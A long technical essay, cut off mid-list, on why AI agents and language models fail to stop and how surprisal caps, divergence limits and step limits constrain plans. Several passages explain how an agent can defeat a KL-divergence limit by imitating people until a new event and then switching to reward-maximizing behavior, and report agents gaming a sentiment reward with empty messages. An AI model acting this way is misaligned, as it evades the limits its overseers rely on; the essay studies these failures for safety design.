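Failures to stop are now rare on ordinary problems. For *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) collected 45,000 answers to 500 competition mathematics problems from three open models (Llama-3.3-70B and two Nemotron reasoning models). Only 31 answers reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating cycle. Chen used nucleus sampling, the method that would make the example model run forever, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. These models almost always stopped anyway, probably because they usually assign a high probability to stopping once they have given an answer.

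The few failures took a long time to run. The last 11 of Llama's 15,000 answers took more than half of the total running time. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached the limit in two of eight trial answers, and Chen abandoned its run because it had become too slow. *Made in Hungary* (2026), a study of Hungarian language models, reports even more frequent failures. On one test, the small reasoning model Racka-4B failed to finish its reasoning within 8,192 tokens in 1,013 of 1,154 responses.

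Looping becomes common when a model always takes the most probable step. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on a high-school mathematics contest at several temperatures. Lower temperatures make sampling favor probable tokens more strongly, and a temperature of zero always selects the most probable token, which is called greedy search. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping.

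Part of their explanation applies directly to plans. Suppose the right next step is one of five that a model cannot tell apart, and people take the right one 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. The best the model can do is give each of the five steps a probability of 14% and going back a probability of 30%. Going back is then the most probable single step, although people usually make progress. An agent that always takes the least surprising step goes back every time and never finishes. Consistent with this, OpenThinker-3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and in 13% of its responses to easy ones.

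*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 problems chosen because they tend to cause loops, such as long division to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of them. With their reasoning modes on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, and neither looped on a standard mathematics contest. These are 2025 models and deliberately difficult problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models loop in normal use. They do suggest that a model with a low average rate of looping can still often fail to stop on particular kinds of task.

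Agents can repeat actions as well as text. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count an agent as looping if it repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B did this at least once in 29% of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57% when it had to work from summaries of that history. The agent repeated its latest tool call 49% of the time when the researchers deleted the record of that call, and 3% of the time when the record was present. In the runs with summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. A single repeated call is a much milder fault than never stopping. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used a stricter test, the same call at least three times in a row, and found this in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's.

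Agents also stop late when they aren't looping. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step while agents fixed software bugs, and later ran the official tests on each version. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the code was correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and went on for 10 more steps, and GPT-6 Luna went on for 6 more. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

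Much of this extra work was reasonable, because the agents could not see the official tests. They spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps checking the fix. Each further check is an ordinary step, and an agent that never reaches enough confidence to stop could keep checking indefinitely. A rule that simply discouraged continuing would remove useful checks along with useless ones.

### Always allowing the end symbol

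Welleck and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one changes the sampler so that it never drops the end symbol. Rescaling the remaining probabilities can only raise the stop probability, so if the original stop probability never falls below some positive floor, the truncated process also ends with probability one.

This remedy needs no retraining, but it shortens plans. In the example model, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.7 keeps A and B, and the remedy adds the end symbol back. Rescaling raises the stop probability from 5% to 6.6% and lowers the average length from 19 actions to about 14. With a threshold of 0.2, only A and the end symbol remain, and the average falls to 9.5 actions. Stricter sampling therefore ends plans sooner, which is worst for tasks that need many steps.

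The remedy also relies on drawing steps at random. If the agent instead searches for the plan it likes best, a rule that always permits the end symbol doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, because an agent that values one more bucket will choose to continue at every step.

### Stop probabilities that must rise

The second remedy changes the model itself. In a self-terminating model, the probability of continuing shrinks at each draw by a factor of at most 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the designer sets. By draw t, the stop probability is therefore at least

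1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

Greedy search must end once this floor passes one half, which happens after about 0.69/ε draws, or about 690 for ε = 0.001 and 6,900 for ε = 0.0001. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Welleck and colleagues found no failures to stop at ε = 0.001 and a few at ε = 0.0001, which fits these estimates.

The guarantee made the models worse at predicting text. With the remedy, the share of GPT-2's texts that reached the limit fell from 37.9% to zero, but surprisal rose by about 0.4 bits per token. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, suspect the cause is the requirement that the stop probability never fall. Their example is the sentence "I am a boy", which can end there or continue with "and you are a girl". The stop probability should be high after "boy" but drop sharply once the sentence continues. Similarly, a plan could end after one finished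 job or continue with another.

Choi and colleagues keep the rising lower bound on the stop probability but let the probability move freely above it. With ε at 0.00001, their version of GPT-2 predicted text as well as the ordinary one. Under greedy search, it still failed to stop within 1,000 tokens in 23% of cases, compared with 27% for the ordinary model. Raising ε to 0.0005 reduced the failure rate to 7% but made the predictions slightly worse.

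Long tasks pay a much higher price than these tests reveal. The floors multiply, so when an agent draws from such a model, its chance of reaching n actions is at most

(1 − ε)^(n(n+1)/2)

The exponent grows with the square of the length. Even with ε at 0.00001, at most 0.7% of plans reach 1,000 steps and about two in a billion reach 2,000. In Chen's experiment, the larger Nemotron model wrote answers with a median length of 2,249 tokens, and this floor would practically rule out answers that long. To let half of all plans reach 20,000 steps, ε would have to be below about 3.5 in a billion, and the guarantee for greedy search would then take effect only after 200 million steps.

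The rising floor does have an advantage for a planner that searches. If the designer builds it into the reference distribution, the minimum surprisal rises with each continuation. With ε at 0.001, the minimum is 1.4 bits for the thousandth continuation and 7.2 bits for the five-thousandth, whereas every continuation in the example model has a surprisal of 0.07 bits. An average band with a fixed upper edge or an every-step band must then eventually reject a plan that keeps going, however ordinary its actions. But this limit comes from the designer's choice of ε, and the reference distribution no longer describes how long people's plans are.

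### A hard limit on steps

A hard limit ends every plan after a set number of steps, whatever the probabilities. It is the only one of these remedies that also stops an agent determined to continue, and it matches Yudkowsky's preference for loops that run a set number of times. Agent software commonly includes such a limit. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), OpenAI's agent toolkit has a maximum number of turns, and the LangChain framework has a maximum number of iterations, with a warning that removing it may cause infinite loops.

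The cost depends on where the designer sets the limit. Chen calculated how many correct answers tighter limits would have cut off:

| Limit (tokens) | Correct answers lost, Nemotron Nano 9B | Correct answers lost, Nemotron Super 49B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| 16,384 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 32,768 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The models' median answer lengths were about 1,900 and 2,200 tokens, so the limit had to be around fifteen times the median to do almost no harm. These figures come from cutting existing answers short, so they can't show whether a model that knew about the limit would have written less.

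Harder problems need more tokens. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested models on problems from an international programming contest. Three models' scores were still rising at their token limits, while a fourth model stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. A limit that is too low can lower scores even on easy tasks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B with a limit of 256 tokens used all of them on reasoning, never reached the answer, and scored 8.4%. The paper recommends raising the limit on trial problems until almost no outputs reach it, and reporting how many do.

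Cutting off a plan can leave a job half done, for example with a tap running, whereas cutting off an answer just wastes computation. It is safer to tell the agent the limit in advance and accept only plans that finish within it, but the agent may then declare success too early. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that the agent should only be able to request to stop, with a separate program checking its evidence before approving the request. This guards against stopping too soon, but the program could keep refusing, so the agent still needs a limit.

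A limit on an agent's steps also does not limit the processes that those steps start. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, a chat service and files. The agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes that had no condition for ending. An agent's own plan can be short and end properly while such a process keeps running. For example, an agent limited to ten steps can use one of them to switch on a pump that fills the cauldron until somebody turns it off.

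## Predictable and repeated steps under a total limit

A cap on total surprisal can replace a limit on steps only if every step uses up part of the cap. If each step has at least c bits of surprisal, a plan that stays within a cap of K bits has at most K/c steps. In the example model, c is 1.07 bits, the surprisal of action A, which is why the 80-bit cap stopped the broom at 70 buckets. If steps can have almost no surprisal, plans with millions of steps may stay within the same cap. Some steps are that predictable from the start because they are routine or forced, and others become predictable because the reference distribution adapts to the plan so far.

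### Routine and forced steps

Many steps follow almost automatically from an earlier decision. Someone who decides to copy out 5,000 lines makes one real choice, and each line after that is nearly certain. A forced step, such as pressing the only button on a screen, has a probability of one and no surprisal. The table shows how many equally predictable steps fit under an 80-bit cap if the end symbol takes 4.32 bits.

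| Probability of each step | Surprisal of each step (bits) | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.475 (action A) | 1.07 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 5,219 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00014 | about 525,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

The cap still guarantees a maximum plan length, because probabilities cannot sum to more than one and so at most 2^80 finite plans can pass. But that maximum depends on the reference distribution and can be very large. If the distribution gives a billion-step routine a probability of one half, the routine has a surprisal of 1 bit, so it passes.

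### Learning from repetition

The example model never learns. It gives the thousandth A in a row the same probability as the first, whereas a person watching would have come to expect it. The simplest predictor that does learn follows Laplace's rule of succession, which Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, derives as follows. An outcome has some fixed but unknown frequency, and the predictor starts by treating every frequency as equally likely. After the outcome has occurred k times in n draws, its probability at the next draw is

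(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose there are two actions, fetching a bucket and doing something else. The first bucket has a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on. The probability of n buckets in a row is the product

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

so their total surprisal is log₂(n + 1) bits.

| Buckets in a row | Surprisal of the last bucket (bits) | Total surprisal (bits) | Total without learning (bits) |
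|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,023 | 0.0014 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1,048,575 | 0.0000014 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

Doubling the length of the row adds about one bit to its total surprisal. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 times, and put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at one in 1,826,215. Under the rule, all those sunrises together have a surprisal of only 20.8 bits.

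These figures leave out the end symbol. If the stop probability stays at 0.05, each continuation still adds 0.07 bits, and an 80-bit cap allows 890 buckets instead of 70. If the predictor also applies Laplace's rule to stopping, the stop probability at draw t falls to 1/(t + 1), and the cap allows more than 100 million buckets.

Hutter considers Laplace's rule too cautious because it assigns probability zero to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, however many black ravens have been observed. He therefore reserves half of the initial weight for the hypothesis that the same outcome always recurs. This change makes the predictor better at recognizing laws, but it also means that even an unending row of buckets has a total surprisal of only 1 bit.

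### Mixtures and the universal predictor

Both of these predictors are Bayesian mixtures, which average the predictions of several models, each weighted by how plausible it is. If a model has an initial weight w, the mixture gives every plan at least w times the probability that the model gives it. In terms of surprisal,

total under the mixture ≤ total under the model + log₂(1/w)

The second term is added only once for the whole plan, however long the plan is. Suppose one person in a million would keep fetching buckets forever once they started. A perfectly accurate model of people must then give the unending plan a probability of at least one in a million, so the plan's total surprisal is at most 19.9 bits and it passes an 80-bit cap.

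In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that includes every model a computer program can express. One way to define his predictor is to feed random coin flips, as a program, to a universal computer, which can run any program. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so if it prints an unending sequence, that sequence has a total surprisal of at most ℓ bits. Every computable unending sequence, such as the digits of π or an endless row of A's, therefore has finite total surprisal, bounded by the length of its shortest program plus a constant that depends on the details of the definition. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that, if a sequence comes from any computable probability distribution, the predictor's probabilities converge rapidly to the true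 ones.

We can learn little from the bound about any particular cap, because program lengths depend on the choice of computer. Hutter regards a constant of 100 as reasonable and even 2^30 as perhaps acceptable. With some computers, an 80-bit cap would reject even the simplest loop. No real machine can run the full predictor. But the result does show that when the predictor is a very good learner, a cap limits the length of a plan's shortest description, which can be short even if the plan is long. By contrast, 300 actions drawn at random from the example model take about 1.75 bits each even for an ideal predictor, or about 525 bits in all. The cap therefore restricts long, varied plans more than long, repetitive ones.

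### Rising probabilities in language models

Language models behave somewhat like these learners. Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, observed that repetition made further repetition more probable, creating a feedback loop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a model with 750 million parameters. They repeated each of 3,000 sentences 100 times and recorded the probability of every token. At the first repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than before. The probabilities kept rising, then leveled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, but the effect appeared even with strings of random words.

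People rarely write this way, and only about 0.02% of sentences in the model's training text repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier. A designer who used such a model as a stand-in for people would get low surprisal for loops that people hardly ever produce.

Current models show the same pattern. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes how token probabilities quickly saturate when a sentence about a cemetery repeats. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on passages repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop were about 400 to 1 in one model and 66 million to 1 in another. The chance of leaving the loop during one repetition ranged from about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.016%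 in Qwen3-8B. At those rates, an 80-bit limit would allow roughly 500 further repetitions in Llama-3.2-3B and 350,000 in Qwen3-8B.

Even so, an unending loop has infinite total surprisal under these models, because a Transformer's stop probability has a positive minimum. But a single token may add almost nothing to that total. Chen and Wang measured chances of leaving a loop as low as about 2 in 10 trillion at a single token.

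Truncation removes even this remainder. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 drops every alternative once the repeated token's probability reaches 90%. In Chen and Wang's tests, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, reached a state where this happened at every token. If a designer measured surprisal under the truncated model, each further repetition would then have a surprisal of zero.

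### A one-time charge for a new policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how an agent could exploit a predictor that learns. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns high reward. Designers often penalize the agent for departing from a base policy that imitates people, to prevent it from earning reward in ways nobody intended.

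The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much more surprisal the agent's plans have, on average, under the base policy than under the agent's own. An agent that always carries out the same plan has no surprisal under its own policy, so its divergence equals the plan's total surprisal under the base policy, and a limit on divergence caps that total. Cohen and colleagues apply the limit to the agent's whole lifetime and to the worst case of what it might observe.

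They first observe that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator, which has limited data, gives it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

The main theorem uses Solomonoff's mixture as the imitator, trained on the actions of trusted people. Suppose that something happens for the first time, an event E. For any target reward v below the highest achievable one, some policy beats the target, and its divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is less than

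K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program for something. U is the goal that the agent maximizes, ξ is the imitator's probability of the history so far, and d is a small constant. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any model of the people in the mixture. Build a second model that behaves identically until E happens and maximizes the reward afterward.
2. The second model needs only a little more code, at most as many bits as the sum above. Call this number Δ. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
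3. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no amount of training data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, models that predict reward-maximizing behavior hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. An agent that follows them has a divergence of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

Imitating people faithfully uses none of the agent's total limit, so the agent can do that until the event and then use the whole limit on the switch. The event can be as simple as the clock reaching a date later than any in the training data. With more data, some simple events will already have happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A designer therefore cannot safely relax the limit much as the training data grows.

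The theorem's strength depends on the size of Δ. A goal such as "add up the rewards" has a short program, but K(vξ) is harder to judge, and Cohen and colleagues give no numerical estimate for a real agent. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find a near-optimal strategy and that such strategies are dangerous. The theorem doesn't prove that an actual language model would give a harmful strategy a probability of, say, one in a million.

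### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, the agent played the teacher, and a separate program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The unmodified Mixtral also served as the base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits).

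The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the program scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further empty messages, so continuing used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the agent managed only partial silence.

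A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They also had GPT-3.5 compare conversations in pairs, and it usually preferred the agent with the smaller budget:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
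|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Unmodified model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total limit the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the teachers' empty messages were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because a larger part of each conversation came after the switch. They therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token. Their 10-nat limit works out at only 0.056 bits per token over 256 tokens. At that rate, a conversation of 1,024 tokens would have allowed the agent 58 bits for a switch.

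The experiment demonstrates the one-time charge clearly, but the strategy the agents found was merely unhelpful, and it depended on a quirk of the reward, which counted an empty reply as neutral. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not confirm the theorem directly, since both the model and the training were too weak. The results also do not show that the highest-reward strategies are simple in general. They come from only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

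### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed alternative changes the imitator to one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that they describe as pessimistic. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.

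If the true model of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. An agent that stays within a divergence limit relative to the imitator therefore also stays within that limit relative to the people. An action that people would never take has zero probability and infinite surprisal, so it exceeds any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

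When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person what to do. The agent asks less often over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest approximating it with several models at once, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

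In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that the proposal works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another points out that a normal goal, such as curing malaria, may require steps that no person would think of. The paper concedes that any such limit could hold back superhuman ability.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address the same problem without limiting surprisal. Their agent believes it could suffer a very large loss, although the true rewards never include one. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might lead to this loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted reward falls too low. They prove that the agent's own policy will not trigger any simple, checkable kind of event before a mentor has done so. This rules out a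 behavior that the earlier theorem relies on, but the agent needs a mentor whose actions are safe.

### Rejecting plans that are too predictable

Whether a two-sided rule rejects loops for having too little surprisal depends on what the rule compares. A band on total surprisal does not reject them. If the predictor learns about both actions and stopping by Laplace's rule, a band of 39 ± 10 bits accepts any row of about 800 to 80,000 buckets, and its lower edge excludes only shorter rows.

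An every-step band uses the predictor's own expectations, which change as the loop repeats. After 1,023 buckets, Laplace's rule gives the next one a surprisal of 0.0014 bits, and the expected surprisal is 0.011 bits. The difference is about 0.01 bits, so the step falls within almost any tolerance. An average band that uses the expected values along the plan is nearly as lenient, because the average surprisal over those 1,023 buckets is only 0.03 bits below the expected average.

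An average band with a fixed benchmark, such as 1.95 bits per step, rejects a pure loop, but an agent can get around it by varying its steps a little, as in the plan that repeats "A, A, C".

Something similar already happens in language models that use DRY, a popular add-on for text generation that lowers the probability of a token that would extend a word-for-word repetition. When Chen and Wang asked models to copy a fixed note into every record of a table, DRY prevented exact copying, and the models put extra spaces into the later copies. DRY also reduced success at repeating a text on request from above 90% to about 10%. Accuracy on mathematics problems dropped by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often reuse the same expressions.

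A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggests checking plans at several scales, so that both each step and a summary of the plan must look normal. "Fetched water all day" might stand out in a summary. The reader cautions that someone would have to test whether odd summaries have lower probability.

### Not learning from the agent's own acts

Laplace's rule gives buckets low surprisal only because it treats the agent's own buckets as evidence about people. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why this is a mistake in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and a model has learned from an expert who always knows which. The model must then choose without that information, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it would the expert's, it infers that its box must contain the prize, although the true chance is still one half.

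Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about hidden causes. The predictor still learns from what happens after an action, but not from the agent's choice to take it. In the bucket example, this keeps the probability of each bucket at 1/2, so 1,023 buckets have 1,023 bits of surprisal instead of 10. It would also weaken the theorem by Cohen and colleagues. The models that predict the switch would never gain weight, so the agent's total could rise by up to Δ bits at every inhuman step instead of only once.

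The pessimistic imitator needs the same precaution. Suppose α is 0.01 and the imitator starts with a weight of 99% on the example model and 1% on a model in which people always choose A until they stop. If it counts the agent's buckets as evidence, 14 of them are enough to remove the example model from the set. After that, each bucket adds only the 0.07 bits for continuing.

But a predictor that ignores earlier choices assigns too much surprisal to consistent plans. Suppose half of all people always fetch water from a well and the other half always use a pump. A plan that makes 20 trips to the well has a true probability of one half, or 1 bit of surprisal. The predictor gives it 20 bits, the same as a plan that switches between well and pump at random, which nobody would follow. The total is then not the plan's surprisal under a model of people.

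The remedy also makes no difference when the steps were predictable from the start. Ortega and colleagues note that both ways of reasoning give the same result when the model can observe everything the expert knew. If the agent is told to keep fetching water, each later bucket may be nearly certain before it has fetched the first.

### Predictable work that does no harm

A cap that leaves room for predictable work has an advantage, because much of that work is harmless. If people check the water level 99% of the time, a hundred checks add only 1.5 bits, so the cap gives the agent no reason to skip them. The same applies to copying records or watering plants.

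However, a repeated step can have low surprisal and still be harmful, because the harm may depend on how often the agent repeats it. Where people can see the damage, a good model of people would predict that they are likely to stop. If 99% of people stop once water reaches the floor, each further bucket has at least 6.6 bits of surprisal. An 80-bit cap then allows at most 12 more, provided the predictor does not come to expect more buckets as the agent continues. If the water drains unseen into a cellar, people have no reason to stop. If each bucket then has a probability of 99.99%, ten thousand more would add a total of 1.4 bits.

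## What counts as one step

The example model treats fetching a bucket as one action. Another description might divide the same work into walking to the well, filling the bucket, carrying it back and pouring it out. The agent does the same thing, but its plan now has four times as many steps. The result is the same for both descriptions under a total limit, but may differ under an average band or an every-step band.

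### Splitting and merging

The chain rule applies within an action as well as between actions. If an action x consists of a choice y followed by a choice z, then

−log₂ p(x) = −log₂ p(y) − log₂ p(z | y)

The same is true for any number of smaller choices. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) make the same point about text in *I've Seen How This Goes*: the total surprisal depends on the string and the model's probabilities, not on how the string is cut into pieces.

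The expected surprisal does change. Suppose that at some point people choose among 21 actions. They take the first half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on down to the last two, which have a probability of about one in a million each. The expected surprisal is about 2 bits, and each of the last two actions has a surprisal of 20 bits, so an every-step band rejects them both at any tolerance below 18 bits.

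We can also describe the same decision as a series of yes/no questions. Is it the first action? If not, is it the second? Both answers are always equally likely, so each has 1 bit of surprisal, which is exactly the expected value. Reaching the last action takes twenty "no" answers, and all of them pass at any tolerance. The action still has 20 bits of surprisal in total, but the expected values now add up to 20 bits instead of 2.

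Each draw in the example model can be split just as easily into up to four yes-or-no questions: does the plan end, is the action A, is it B, and is it C? The answers to the first question have surprisals of 4.32 and 0.07 bits, and every answer to the others has a surprisal of 1 bit. Drawing an A therefore takes two questions, while drawing a C takes four.

| Long plan | Average per action (bits) | Average per question (bits) |
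|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary mix | 1.82 | 0.66 |
| Only C | 3.07 | 0.77 |
| Expected value | 1.95 | 0.73 |

An average band with a tolerance of 0.25 bits accepts only the ordinary mix when each whole action counts as a step, but it accepts all three plans when each question counts as a step. There are about 2.7 questions per draw, so the designer might reduce the tolerance in proportion, to 0.09 bits. The band then rejects the row of A's again but still accepts the row of C's.

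Merging steps can also get an action accepted. An every-step band with a tolerance of 1 bit rejects C on its own. If "A, then C" counts as one step, that step passes because its surprisal is 4.15 bits, only 0.35 more than the expected value for two draws. When the whole plan counts as one step, the average, the step's surprisal and the total are equal, so both bands become a band on total surprisal around 39 bits.

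### Describing the same plan

Splitting preserves the total only if the finer description picks out the same plan. If several fine descriptions correspond to one plan, the designer has to add up their probabilities. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, state this condition for research on reading, where psychologists want the surprisal of words but language models give probabilities for tokens. Their method assigns every string of symbols σ to exactly one sequence of units u, and sets

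p(u) = Σ p(σ), summed over all strings σ assigned to u

Someone can type "Hale cited Levy" with one space between the words or with three. Both strings represent the same three words, so the probability of the words includes the probability of each string.

A designer who skips this sum overstates the surprisal of plans. Suppose a language model serves as the reference distribution and each action has four equally likely wordings. Scoring only the wording the agent used adds 2 bits per action. An ordinary 19-action plan then has a surprisal of 77 bits instead of 39, and an 80-bit cap allows only 19 ordinary actions instead of 41.

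The finer description must also mark where each action ends. Kiegeland and colleagues point out that adding up the surprisals of a word's characters omits the boundary after the word. "Fetch a bucket of paint" starts with the same characters as "fetch a bucket", so without a boundary, the surprisal of those characters reflects the combined probability of both actions and is too low for "fetch a bucket" alone.

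Even the boundaries can be ambiguous. In one of their Chinese examples, the same character can end the word for "paddle" or begin the word for "auction", which gives the sentence two readings. They avoid such cases by assuming a single correct division. A designer would have to make the same assumption for an act that could belong to either of two actions, such as emptying a bucket over a dirty floor.

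To test whether the choice of unit matters in practice, they used GPT-2 to predict how long 46 people looked at each part of 12 short texts. Surprisal improved the predictions of total reading time when the units were words but not when they were single characters. They conclude that the surprisal of the next unit is well defined only after someone has chosen the units.

### Scores on multiple-choice tests

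Researchers who test language models have faced this choice for years. A common way to run a multiple-choice test is to calculate how probable the model finds each answer and to count the most probable one as its choice. The answers differ in length, so the totals favor short ones. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a 2021 analysis by Leo Gao, compares four scores. In terms of surprisal, the answer with the lowest score wins:

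| Score | Calculation | Depends on the tokenizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized | total surprisal of the answer | no |
| Per token | total / number of tokens | yes |
| Per byte | total / number of bytes | no |
| Relative to no question | total given the question − total without it | no |

Two models could give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores if their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cut it differently. For this reason, the research group EleutherAI left the per-token score out of lm-evaluation-harness, its widely used testing program, although OpenAI had used that score for most of GPT-3's tests. By default, the program now reports accuracy both without normalization and with scores divided by the number of characters. It can also divide by the number of bytes.

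A per-token average can favor an answer simply because the tokenizer splits it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives an example from grammar tests in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. When the singular took two tokens and the plural one, the singular always had the lower average surprisal after early training. A likely reason is that the second token is easy to predict from the first. If the first token has 6 bits of surprisal and the second has 0.2, the average is 3.1 bits, so the two-token form beats a one-token form with 4 bits, even though its total of 6.2 bits makes it less probable.

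*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) rejects the per-token average because it replaces a bias toward short answers with a bias toward predictable ones. In its tests, the total, the per-token average and the score relative to a neutral prompt agreed on the chosen answer only about 60% of the time. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that dividing by length often overcorrects and favors long answers. It proposes stating in advance how likely each answer length is and using that to calculate each answer's probability.

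Papers still differ in how they normalize. *LUMOS* (2026) averages over tokens, while *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by characters on five tests, uses a score relative to a neutral context on three, and does not normalize on one. These choices may affect which model looks best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian language models in two ways and got largely opposite rankings. The two setups also differed in how they presented the questions and combined the results, so normalization may explain only part of the reversal.

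Competing wordings are a problem here too. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer, so a test that lists only "computer" underrates that answer. The paper corrects for this with a version of the relative score. That score would be a poor test for plans, though, because it measures how much the task raises an action's probability. An action that people take only one time in a million when given the task would still score very well if they took it one time in a billion without the task.

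Per-token averages also distort comparisons between models on ordinary text. Jessica Taylor and Vie McCoy measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, for models from several families on the same Wikipedia text. Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.10 and Gemma 3 27B had 4.74, or 2.04 and 2.24 bits per token. But Mixtral's tokenizer cut the text into 328,704 tokens and Gemma's into 294,912, so Mixtral's total surprisal was about 670,000 bits and Gemma's was about 662,000. Gemma therefore predicted the text slightly better. Taylor and McCoy corrected for this by dividing every model's total by the same number of tokens, which raised Mixtral's perplexity by 21.6%.

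### Two early planners

Some early planners built on language models chose their steps by probability, and they ran into both kinds of length bias. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, had GPT-3 and the related model Codex plan household tasks in a simulated home. A step is a short action phrase, such as "open fridge". The planner builds a plan as follows:

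1. The language model writes several candidate phrases for the next action.
2. A second model compares each phrase with the 47,522 actions that the simulator allows.
3. Each pairing gets a score, which is the similarity in meaning plus a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the phrase's tokens.
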